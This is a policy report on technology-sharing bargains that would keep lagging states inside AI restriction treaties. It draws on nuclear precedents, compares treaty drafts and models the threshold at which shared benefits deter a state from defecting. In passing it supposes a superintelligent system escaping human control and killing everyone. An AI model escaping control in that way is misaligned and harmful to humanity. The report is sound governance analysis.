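# Technology-sharing bargains to keep lagging states inside AI restriction treaties

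## What a technology-sharing bargain is and why it is proposed

In a technology-sharing bargain, a state accepts limits on a dangerous technology, and inspections to verify compliance, in return for access to the technology's permitted uses. The best-known example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. Most states renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty in exchange for a claim to help with nuclear power, medicine and research. Several writers on AI governance have proposed a similar exchange for agreements that restrict AI.

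The exchange matters most for a tool-only treaty, which would permit narrow AI tools and ban or halt general, autonomous or superintelligent systems. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, is a narrow tool that such a treaty would permit. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence far better than any person could, and it does nothing else. A banned system might be an AI agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan on computers, in any field and more capably than human experts. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) describes a more modest agent that books a family holiday, and warns that nobody has a strong guarantee of controlling agents smarter than people.

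### The defection problem

Suppose every state signs a tool-only treaty at a time when a few states have the best models and most of the advanced chips and engineers. The treaty stops work on general systems but does not redistribute those assets, so the ranking at signing tends to last. A lagging state, meaning one whose own AI capability is well behind the leaders', can keep improving its narrow tools, but the leaders can do the same with more chips and staff, in one field after another.

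The banned system offers a way round this, because a general system able to do the work of researchers in every field would let its owner catch up in all of them at once. It might also help design its own successor. The reward for building it grows if the treaty works, because a state that continues in secret after the leaders have stopped has no competitor ahead of it. O'Keefe thinks that AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, in which the first countries to develop it may take an outsized share of the benefit and make it harder for the rest to catch up. Under a treaty, that tendency would reward the first state to break the treaty. From here on, "defection" means building what the treaty bans, secretly or openly, including after withdrawing from it.

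A government that expected a superintelligent system to escape control and kill everyone, including its builders, would not be tempted to build one first and would need no inducement to abstain. The temptation arises for governments that think the danger is small or manageable, or that suspect the leading states of exaggerating it to protect their lead. Such optimism is easy to find, even in the leading states. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that superintelligence was "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". The head of a lagging state could hold the same view and have more to gain by acting on it.

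Leaders and lagging states can both defect from a restriction treaty, and a lagging state will worry that the leader might. But a lagging state that complies also gives up its best chance of overtaking the leader, while a leader that complies keeps its lead. A technology-sharing bargain is an attempt to compensate the lagging state for losing that chance. O'Keefe describes benefit sharing as compensation for what states lose by accepting safety rules and controls on the spread of the technology.

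### Three kinds of lagging state

How much a state would need depends on what it could build without the bargain, and lagging states differ enormously in this.

A near rival, most obviously China, could build the banned system by itself, perhaps only a little later than the leader. O'Keefe noted in 2024 that China was trying to establish an independent semiconductor industry despite American export controls on chips and the machines that make them. Narrow tools would probably do little to persuade such a state, since it can make most of them at home. It wants parity, and proof that the leader has also stopped. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That offer would fall short of parity because China would get good hardware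 but remain behind the United States.

Middle powers, such as Brazil and Indonesia, can run data centres and adapt existing models but depend on imported chips. A single middle power probably could not build a general system from scratch, but it might still obtain one by using chips already on its soil and a copy of somebody else's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or by hosting a rival's project. Middle powers want a reliable supply of chips and some say over the rules. Recent events have given them reason to worry about supply. CNA reports that since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in America. Washington aimed to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries, so the five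 states face these controls because of a dispute between the United States and China.

Low-income countries lack the chips and the specialists for either course. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites a United Nations envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six. Their membership matters even though few people would expect a secret superintelligence project there. A treaty without them would look like a cartel of the rich, and a state outside the treaty could rent its territory to a project banned elsewhere.

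Poorer states ask for more than finished tools. At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley's view that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A supplier that only lets countries use a model on the supplier's own computers would, at most, meet the wish to use AI, but not to build or test it.

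The bargain therefore appeals most to low-income countries, which pose the least threat to the treaty, while the near rival that threatens it most has the least use for the permitted technology.

### The nuclear model

From 1946 to 1954 the United States developed nuclear technology and shared none of it, a strategy that Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* calls "develop and deny". On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different policy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* summarises it as a grand bargain in which states would accept international oversight and limits on weapons work in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and expertise. The policy was also a Cold War strategy, intended to reinforce American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence.

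After a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954, the United States moved to what Acton calls "develop and disseminate", under which a state sells a technology on conditions, such as international monitoring, meant to keep it out of weapons. It has exported light water reactors on these terms since the 1950s. Since 1976, the United States has mostly followed a policy of "desist and discourage" for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Under this policy, it refrains from reprocessing and urges others to do the same. A tool-only treaty would apply the first policy to narrow AI tools and the second to general systems.

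The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Its founders tasked it with both promoting peaceful nuclear energy and limiting military use (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). It can carry out inspections, and its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone itself.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty then turned the bargain into law. It divides its members by a date. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all others count as non-nuclear-weapon states however capable they later become. It is, in other words, a treaty that froze a ranking. Its first four articles contain the exchange:

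- Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them.
- Under Article III, non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting meant to detect diversion to weapons) on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Every member also promises not to supply them with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless safeguards apply.
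- Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to peaceful nuclear energy, in conformity with Articles I and II. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful use, and those able to do so are to help others, with regard for the needs of developing regions.

A state can tell whether it has kept its promise not to make a bomb, but the promise of help in return is less precise. Article IV doesn't specify how much help a state is owed, at what price or by when, and the phrase "fullest possible" leaves much to the supplier's judgement.

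The exchange also depends on dual-use technology, which has both permitted and prohibited uses. Enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, yields fuel for most power reactors and, taken further, material for a bomb. Inspectors therefore measure the material passing through a plant. Acton explains that the uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant must equal the amount in its product and waste, so a shortfall points to diversion. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as a significant quantity. Inspectors can have only statistical confidence in their findings because they rely on samples and their measurements contain error. Safeguards, which Acton says are commonly compared to a burglar alarm, cannot physically prevent a state from using its plants for weapons, but they deter it through the threat of early exposure.

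Inspectors have much less to count in AI than in nuclear technology. Hatz points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material, and that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A nuclear-style bargain for AI therefore needs another way to define which technology is permitted and another way to detect violations.

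### Two rival hypotheses

The case for sharing rests on the hypothesis that benefits give a state something to lose by breaking the treaty. If its hospitals, power grid and laboratories relied on shared tools, its government would have to weigh the harm of losing them before it defected. The threat of loss can deter a breach only if the supplier can withdraw the tools in response and the recipient cannot get comparable ones elsewhere.

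The opposing hypothesis is that sharing benefits makes cheating easier. Chips, model weights and trained engineers remain useful to a state after it has broken its promise, and it would need some of them for the banned project. O'Keefe, who favours sharing, warns that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient defect and keep the shared computing hardware and model weights.

Hatz credits Atoms for Peace with helping to create the IAEA and shape norms of nuclear cooperation, but also finds that it accelerated proliferation in some cases. The useful question is which effect is larger for each kind of help and each kind of state.

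If benefits keep states compliant, recipients should break their commitments less often than similar states that received little, and the threat of losing the benefits should change what governments do. If benefits mainly make cheating easier, recipients should start prohibited programmes more often, or get further with them. Simply comparing the two groups can mislead, because suppliers choose whom to help, often friends who were unlikely to cheat, while a government that already wants a weapon has an extra reason to ask for help. Wasil and colleagues conclude from their case studies that international agreements use benefit-sharing to encourage participation. This is even weaker evidence that benefits prevent cheating, because a state can join for the benefits and cheat afterwards.

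### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No binding tool-only treaty exists, and no government has formally offered lagging states access to narrow tools in return for giving up general ones. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes the White House Accord of September 2026, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed, as a one-page voluntary pledge. The pledge commits companies to internal controls and outside auditors, and places no duty on any state. The companies were still putting it into effect in early December. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that they promised to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

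In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' statements. The American statement calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this.

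Neither government has moved towards limits on what it may build. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. One analyst told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. There is some pressure for limits within the United States. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and one Democratic member, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, but a ban would need much wider support to become law or part of a treaty.

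Other governments have gone further in their statements. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (dpa-AFX) reports that eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed President Macron's Paris Call by late November, and that Macron argued that agreement to its principles should be a condition of market access. That would tie a benefit to a limit, but market access does little for a state that has no AI to sell. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth. In Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to draw up, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, and its proposals for shared computing power did not include a matching duty to refrain from building anything.

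The next opening is probably the G20, which Britain chairs after the United States. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for an AI "pact" at its Manchester summit in November 2027, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need American and Chinese consent. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the United States was going into the December 2026 summit in Miami wanting members to create no new AI oversight bodies.

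## What AI treaty proposals offer lagging states

There is no government offer to examine, so the only terms available are in plans that researchers have written since 2023. Most of these plans would reward a joining state with access to advanced AI chips, and few would give it a finished AI tool. The plans also differ in what a state must give up. Some would ban general AI systems while others would only regulate them, and a state that gives up less needs less compensation.

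### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe proposes three linked commitments. Members would hold frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to common safety standards within their borders, share the benefits of safe systems, and act together to stop non-members from building or obtaining high-risk ones.

This scheme is less restrictive than a tool-only treaty. It would not cover general models without dangerous capabilities, and O'Keefe expects that developers could release many of the dangerous ones with technical safeguards and ordinary law enforcement. A lagging state could therefore join and still try to build a frontier system, provided the system met the standards.

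The states that gain most from frontier AI would have to fund programmes that spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. O'Keefe suggests letting each recipient choose from subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and institution-building at home, or cash. He wants recipients to help write these commitments from the start. Many people in the Global South feel that the benefit-sharing programmes of bodies like the IAEA fell short of their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions attached.

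A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. The threat is credible because the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. They already coordinate export controls on chips, and O'Keefe would extend those controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of high-risk models. Expulsion would do more harm to a country that used models on foreign computers or needed a steady supply of new chips than to one that already had the chips and a copy of the weights.

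### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). MIRI's staff expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The draft comes close to a tool-only treaty. Scher and colleagues group it with other plans to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready, including Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

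Their limits apply to the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic):

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone in a member state could train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval in advance, would have to admit inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, members would ban training, unless the treaty's technical body made an exception.

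Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a lagging state could not legally train an equivalent. It could keep using existing models, including those that anyone can download, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

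The rules are looser for narrow tools. The head of the technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that he or she judged safe, even above the upper limit. Article VIII encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

In return for accepting the limits, a member could keep its AI chips and buy more. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. Scher and colleagues describe this access to chips as a positive incentive to join.

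Scher and colleagues are much more cautious about the machines that make chips, because they fear that a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A member could buy these machines only with the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. This caution is reasonable, but it gives a middle power hoping to make its own chips no assurance that it ever could.

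For most members, the main benefit is permission to keep buying and using chips they can often buy today. A low-income country with hardly any chips would gain little from that permission. It would also have no claim on the leaders' best narrow tools, because Article XIII gives members no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. However, an appendix on a gradual path towards the treaty mentions pooled resources that would let nations benefit from AI advances.

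The penalties are far more detailed. A state that stayed outside could not buy AI chips from members, and the coalition might impose economic sanctions to press it to join. If there were credible evidence that any state was working towards superintelligence, members could go beyond trade restrictions and visa bans to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its facilities. An outsider with modest needs could still rent monitored chips in a member state over the internet, unless the coalition closed that route too.

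A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the United States and China approved, or make them permanently unusable. This is the most direct answer in any of the plans to O'Keefe's worry about recipients that defect and keep the hardware. Its obvious weakness is that a government that has decided to build a banned system has little reason to spend a year giving up the equipment it needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

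### Import permits, audits and good faith

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes rewarding good regulation with access to advanced chips. Each country would first set up its own controls on frontier AI, which an International AI Agency would certify. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research, access and benefit sharing.

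Belfield considers access to chips the key incentive, because countries need them both to train frontier models and to run models for large numbers of users. A country that stopped complying would lose the right to import more. It would presumably keep the chips it had already received, so the penalty would take effect slowly, as those chips aged and its neighbours received newer ones.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), requires less of its members. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to submit to audits of the model, its security and the developer's management. An international network of government safety institutes could pause the work if it found the risks unacceptable. A lagging state could therefore keep trying to build a general system unless the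 auditors stopped it. Scholefield and colleagues deliberately exclude global inequality because the proposals they review do not address it directly.

Several plans in their review would send the most advanced work to an international laboratory. One, the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, would have sole permission to develop models above 10²³ FLOP. Another, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would take over at 10²⁴ FLOP. A near rival or an ambitious middle power might prefer a place in such a laboratory to a supply of finished tools, because its scientists would learn how to build the best systems. But a joint laboratory working on general systems would do what a tool-only treaty forbids, and a state that later left would take that knowledge with it.

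*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains the weakest promise to share AI's benefits. The draft treaty would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards from 10²¹. Its one-sentence Article VII commits states to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but names no supplier, fund, technology or date. Even Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further, committing members to facilitate an exchange of equipment and information. A member could leave Miotti's treaty on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the draft sets no penalty for leaving.

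The table compares the five plans from the point of view of a lagging state.

| Proposal | What the state gets | What it must do | If it refuses, cheats or leaves | Who would want it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | A choice of subsidised models, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI and help keep high-risk systems from non-members | No frontier chips or software | Developing countries and chip importers |
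| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Purchase and supervised use of AI chips | Obey the training limits, admit inspectors and stop restricted research | No chip purchases, possible sanctions and force; a leaver gives up or disables its large clusters | China, then middle powers with data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Imports of advanced chips | Run a certified system of frontier AI regulation | No further chip imports | Chip importers |
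| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Freedom to build large models that pass audits | Submit to audits and obey orders to pause | Safety institutes can pause a member's project | States with large AI projects of their own |
| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti) | A promise of good-faith work on sharing | Ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹ | No stated penalty for leaving | No particular group |

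Only the MIRI draft offers a near rival anything substantial, and the offer is political. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto, so China would have an equal say over the rules. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP in person, including runs in the United States, so China could check that the Americans had stopped. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead. They put China first because they estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

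It could be hard to persuade other states to accept the same arrangement. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both the United States and China, and either could refuse. Other states might join the Executive Council later or take part in some of its discussions, but the two founders would decide which states could do so.

China has much less reason to want Chips for Peace or the Secure Chips Agreement, because both rely on control of a supply chain that China is trying to replace. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. Belfield also proposes a joint American and allied project to build frontier AI, and agreements with adversaries are the last of its five phases.

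### Why a leading state would share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, identifies three motives for sharing AI's benefits. Some advocates want to speed up growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to control their own technology. The third motive is geopolitical, since a leading state can use access to AI to win allies, expand its companies' markets or persuade other governments to accept safety rules. A technology-sharing bargain fits this third motive, because access would depend on joining the treaty and complying with it.

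Lagging states with different motives need different offers. Cash or a good medical application would help a state that wants growth. A state that wants technological independence needs chips, data and trained engineers, which it would also need for a banned project. Dennis and colleagues warn that strict conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models, could undermine a recipient's independence. The whole purpose of a tool-only treaty is to ban the development of certain models, so the bargain can make a lagging state richer and healthier but not fully independent in technology. Advocates should probably stop implying that it can do so.

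Recipients also have to worry about losing access. If a country has planned a hospital system around a foreign model and the supplier withdraws it, the country may be worse off than if it had never accepted the offer. Dennis and colleagues therefore call for ways to hold suppliers to their commitments. Such commitments are hard to reconcile with a bargain that relies on the threat of withdrawal, so the treaty would need to distinguish withdrawal over a proven breach from withdrawal over an unrelated dispute.

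Sharing could either ease or intensify competition over AI. If a leader credibly promised to share its technology and profits, a lagging state would be harmed less by losing the race and would have less reason to take risks to win. But Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which some kinds of sharing make the race more intense. A shared technology may bring a distant follower close enough to think it can win, so it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Which effect is stronger depends on what the leader shares and how far behind the recipient is.

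For near rivals, the report suggests only that the United States, if it ever gained an extremely dominant position, might offer restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, separates benefit sharing from power sharing, though it describes the line between them as fuzzy. Money and monitored access to a model might satisfy a country that wants better public services, but a rival that fears American domination would want a share of the power.

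*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, tries to combine sharing with restriction. It proposes redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and providing training, while preventing the proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", so restriction is part of the definition. The framework is for the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most people live, and it sets out what these states need before they can use shared technology. This is more realistic than assuming that access alone produces benefits. But two of the aims still conflict, because teaching people to build AI systems spreads some of the skill that non-proliferation is supposed to contain.

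### The missing weapons-grade line

Hatz objects that AI has no clear equivalent of weapons-grade material, which is a serious problem for any technology-sharing bargain. The parties need to know what a supplier may share and what a recipient is entitled to, but nobody has a test that separates a permitted narrow tool from the beginnings of a general system.

Most treaty authors argue that a treaty can limit training computation as a proxy for capability. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count and which suppliers can withhold. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but say that nobody can confidently predict, before a system is trained, what it will be able to do. Testing it after training would not be enough either. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024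 statement by Britain's AI safety institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

The reply works only in part. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The right threshold also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Half a million dollars' worth of chips running for a week could then train a model that needed special permission when the treaty began.

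Scher and colleagues would slow this down by banning research that makes general systems cheaper or more capable. They would also let the technical body change the limits, for 30 days on its own authority and for longer if the United States and China agreed. Miotti's draft has members review its upper limit at least once a year. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the bargain because a lagging state would accept permanent restrictions in exchange for a set of permitted technologies that other governments could shrink.

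A limit on computation also measures a system's size, which does not show whether the system is narrow. A large weather-prediction model could exceed the threshold, while a small general-purpose agent could fall well below it. The MIRI draft makes finer distinctions through exceptions for particular uses and a list of approved techniques. Officials would have to decide case by case, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. A bargain is still possible without a weapons-grade line, but it would depend on a committee's judgement instead of a measurement, so lagging states would have good reason to ask for seats on the committee.

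### A general-purpose technology in a nuclear frame

A broader criticism is that AI is too general a technology for a nuclear-style treaty. O'Keefe concedes that AI models and chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Most countries can easily do without the uranium, but a country without advanced chips might fall behind in medicine, manufacturing and government.

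This gives suppliers more leverage but makes it harder to justify using it. Cutting off a violator would harm patients and businesses that had nothing to do with the violation. Governments that supply chips would also face pressure from their own companies to keep selling. Such a broad penalty may frighten a small state into compliance, but a supplier might hesitate to impose it for anything less than a flagrant breach.

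Belfield answers that the nuclear model needs to cover only frontier training, which relies on large, visible and expensive data centres. He thinks AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because many steps in its supply chain have only one to three companies. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. He admits that his plans would make less sense if more computation stopped producing better models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

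His answer is stronger on how to restrict AI than on how to reward restraint. Private companies own most of the technology that a bargain would share, and they already sell it widely. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries in January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times and that prices for advanced models were falling rapidly. They warn that benefit sharing could be redundant if markets spread AI quickly enough.

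To change a government's decision, the treaty would have to provide something the government could not buy or download. This might be a superhuman tool that its developer had kept off the market, or enough computing power to run such a tool across a whole health service. Chips for Peace comes closest to offering that much computing power, through its reserved capacity. None of the five plans gives a lagging state a right to unreleased superhuman tools.

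## When a benefit is large enough to keep a state from defecting

A benefit can keep a state in a treaty only if the state expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Political scientists have worked out what this requires for nuclear weapons, using models in which one state could build a weapon and another might reward it for not doing so. Much of their reasoning also applies to a tool-only treaty, although superintelligence would be more valuable and less familiar than a bomb.

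### Butter for bombs

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, describes a bargain between a rising state, which could build nuclear weapons, and a declining state, which would lose power if it did. They bargain in one period after another, with no final round. Building costs the rising state something, but the weapons strengthen its hand in later bargaining. Spaniel finds three possible outcomes:

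- If the declining state can credibly threaten a preventive war, the rising state does not build and gets no concessions.
- If weapons cost too much to build, the rising state again does not build and gets nothing.
- If neither the threat nor the cost is enough, the declining state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, and the rising state accepts.

Suppose a weapon would let a rising state extract an extra 20 a year from its rival, but building and keeping it would cost the equivalent of 5 a year. The rising state would prefer any payment above 15 to having the weapon, and the rival would prefer making any payment below 20 to facing it. Any payment between 15 and 20 leaves both better off because it saves the 5 that would have gone into building and keeping the weapon.

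Phil Arena explains why the rising state would not take the concessions and build anyway in Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post on an early version of the model. The concessions arrive in every period, and together they are worth more to the rising state than a weapon it would have to pay for. The declining state keeps making them because the rising state would start building if they stopped. Spaniel had expected the opposite result. He recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that he began the work in 2009, after watching President Obama offer Iran concessions, to show that such diplomacy was bound to fail.

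*Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) offers two explanations for why states might still proliferate when such deals are possible. First, a rival may be unsure what the rising state can do or has already done, which can lead it to risk an offer that is too low. Second, the rising state may expect to lose its ability to build. Its rival would then have no reason to keep providing benefits, so the state cannot trust a promise to continue them and may build while it still can.

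This second explanation raises a problem for a tool-only treaty. The better the MIRI draft's limits on research and chips worked, the less a lagging state could do if its suppliers stopped sharing. A government that foresaw this might refuse to sign. The treaty could give suppliers another reason to keep sharing, such as a deposit that a neutral body would hold and give to the lagging states if the suppliers stopped. Letting lagging states keep enough capacity to restart a programme would also work in theory, but it would preserve the danger that the treaty is meant to remove.

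Cheap weapons can also ruin the bargain. According to Duck of Minerva, a rising state that can build them too easily gains so much bargaining power that its rival loses interest in concessions and may prefer to attack. The rising state does best when weapons are affordable but unattractive to build. Spaniel therefore finds that making weapons more expensive to build often benefits both sides. Similarly, a ban on research that makes general AI systems cheaper to train might help lagging states by keeping a deal worthwhile.

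Taken literally, the model would give no concessions to low-income countries, since they cannot afford to build a general system, or to states whose data centres the leaders could safely bomb. China would get concessions because it could build a general system and has nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Middle powers with large data centres might get them too. There is still a case for offering concessions to states that would never build such a system. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers were able to coerce a few states over nuclear weapons only because most others complied voluntarily under a grand bargain.

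Threats of force can encourage a state to arm. In Benson and Wen (2010), *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, a state that expects an attack arms itself because weapons would help it fight, and its rival attacks because it expects to face a dangerous armed state. This cycle is probably weaker for AI, because a half-trained system would be little use in a war. A government that feared air strikes might still hide its data centres or speed up development.

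### Early deals and late deals

In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe argue that states can strike such a bargain only if they would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict. They expect deals to be most likely early, when a weapons programme is rudimentary, and late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. The threat of sanctions enforces an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one, but by then the state with the programme can demand much more. Bas and Coe report that the historical record of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

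In another of Bas and Coe's models, a rival can see a programme only imperfectly and waits to attack until success seems imminent. This suggests why deals are rarer when a programme is halfway to success. By then it may be too advanced for sanctions to stop, but not advanced enough for anyone to attack.

The most worrying result is that a state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. Suppliers would therefore want lagging states to join a tool-only treaty while those states' AI projects were still small. They would also have to convince those states that later offers would be no better, which is hard because a leader whose rival was close to superintelligence would concede almost anything.

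The leading state might not have time to make a late offer, however. Because an AI system's abilities are hard to predict before training, it might miss its last chance to bargain, or it might attack a project that would have failed. Bas and Coe's model of imperfect observation allows for both surprise proliferation and possibly "mistaken" preventive wars.

### A compliance threshold

Spaniel's basic model assumes that nobody can build in secret, which is a poor assumption for AI. The following example allows for secrecy. It is this report's own, and all its numbers are invented.

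- g is the benefit that a complying state receives each period.
- c is the cost of a covert project each period.
- p is the chance each period that the project succeeds, and V is what success is worth.
- q is the chance each period that inspectors catch it, and L is the penalty.
- δ (delta) is the weight that the state puts on the next period compared with this one.

Either success or discovery ends both the project and the benefit. A state that always complies gets g now, δg next period, δ²g after that and so on, which adds up to g / (1 − δ).

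Call the value of cheating W. A cheating state receives g and pays c in the current period. In the next, it wins V with chance p, loses L with chance q, or faces the same gamble again:

W = g − c + δ(pV − qL + (1 − p − q)W)

Solving for W gives:

W = (g − c + δ(pV − qL)) / (1 − δ(1 − p − q))

The state complies if g / (1 − δ) is at least as large as W. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in g gives the threshold:

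**g ≥ (1 − δ)(δ(pV − qL) − c) / (δ(p + q))**

The expected gain from a period of cheating, not counting the lost benefit, is δ(pV − qL) − c. The benefit ends with probability p + q, so a given benefit deters cheating more when that sum is larger.

Let δ = 0.9, p = 0.05, q = 0.10, V = 200, L = 20 and c = 2. The expected prize is 10 and the expected penalty is 2, a difference of 8. Discounting this by one period gives 7.2, and subtracting the cost leaves 5.2. Multiplying by 0.1 and dividing by 0.135 gives a threshold of about 3.9.

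With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a prize of 200 is worth the same as 20 per period forever. A benefit of 3.9 per period can still be enough to keep a state from defecting, because a covert project has only a one-in-three chance of succeeding before inspectors catch it.

Now suppose that the shared tool is dual-use and also helps the covert project, perhaps by writing better software for it.

| Situation | p | q | Benefit needed per period |
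|---|---|---|---|
| The tool does not help the project | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3.9 |
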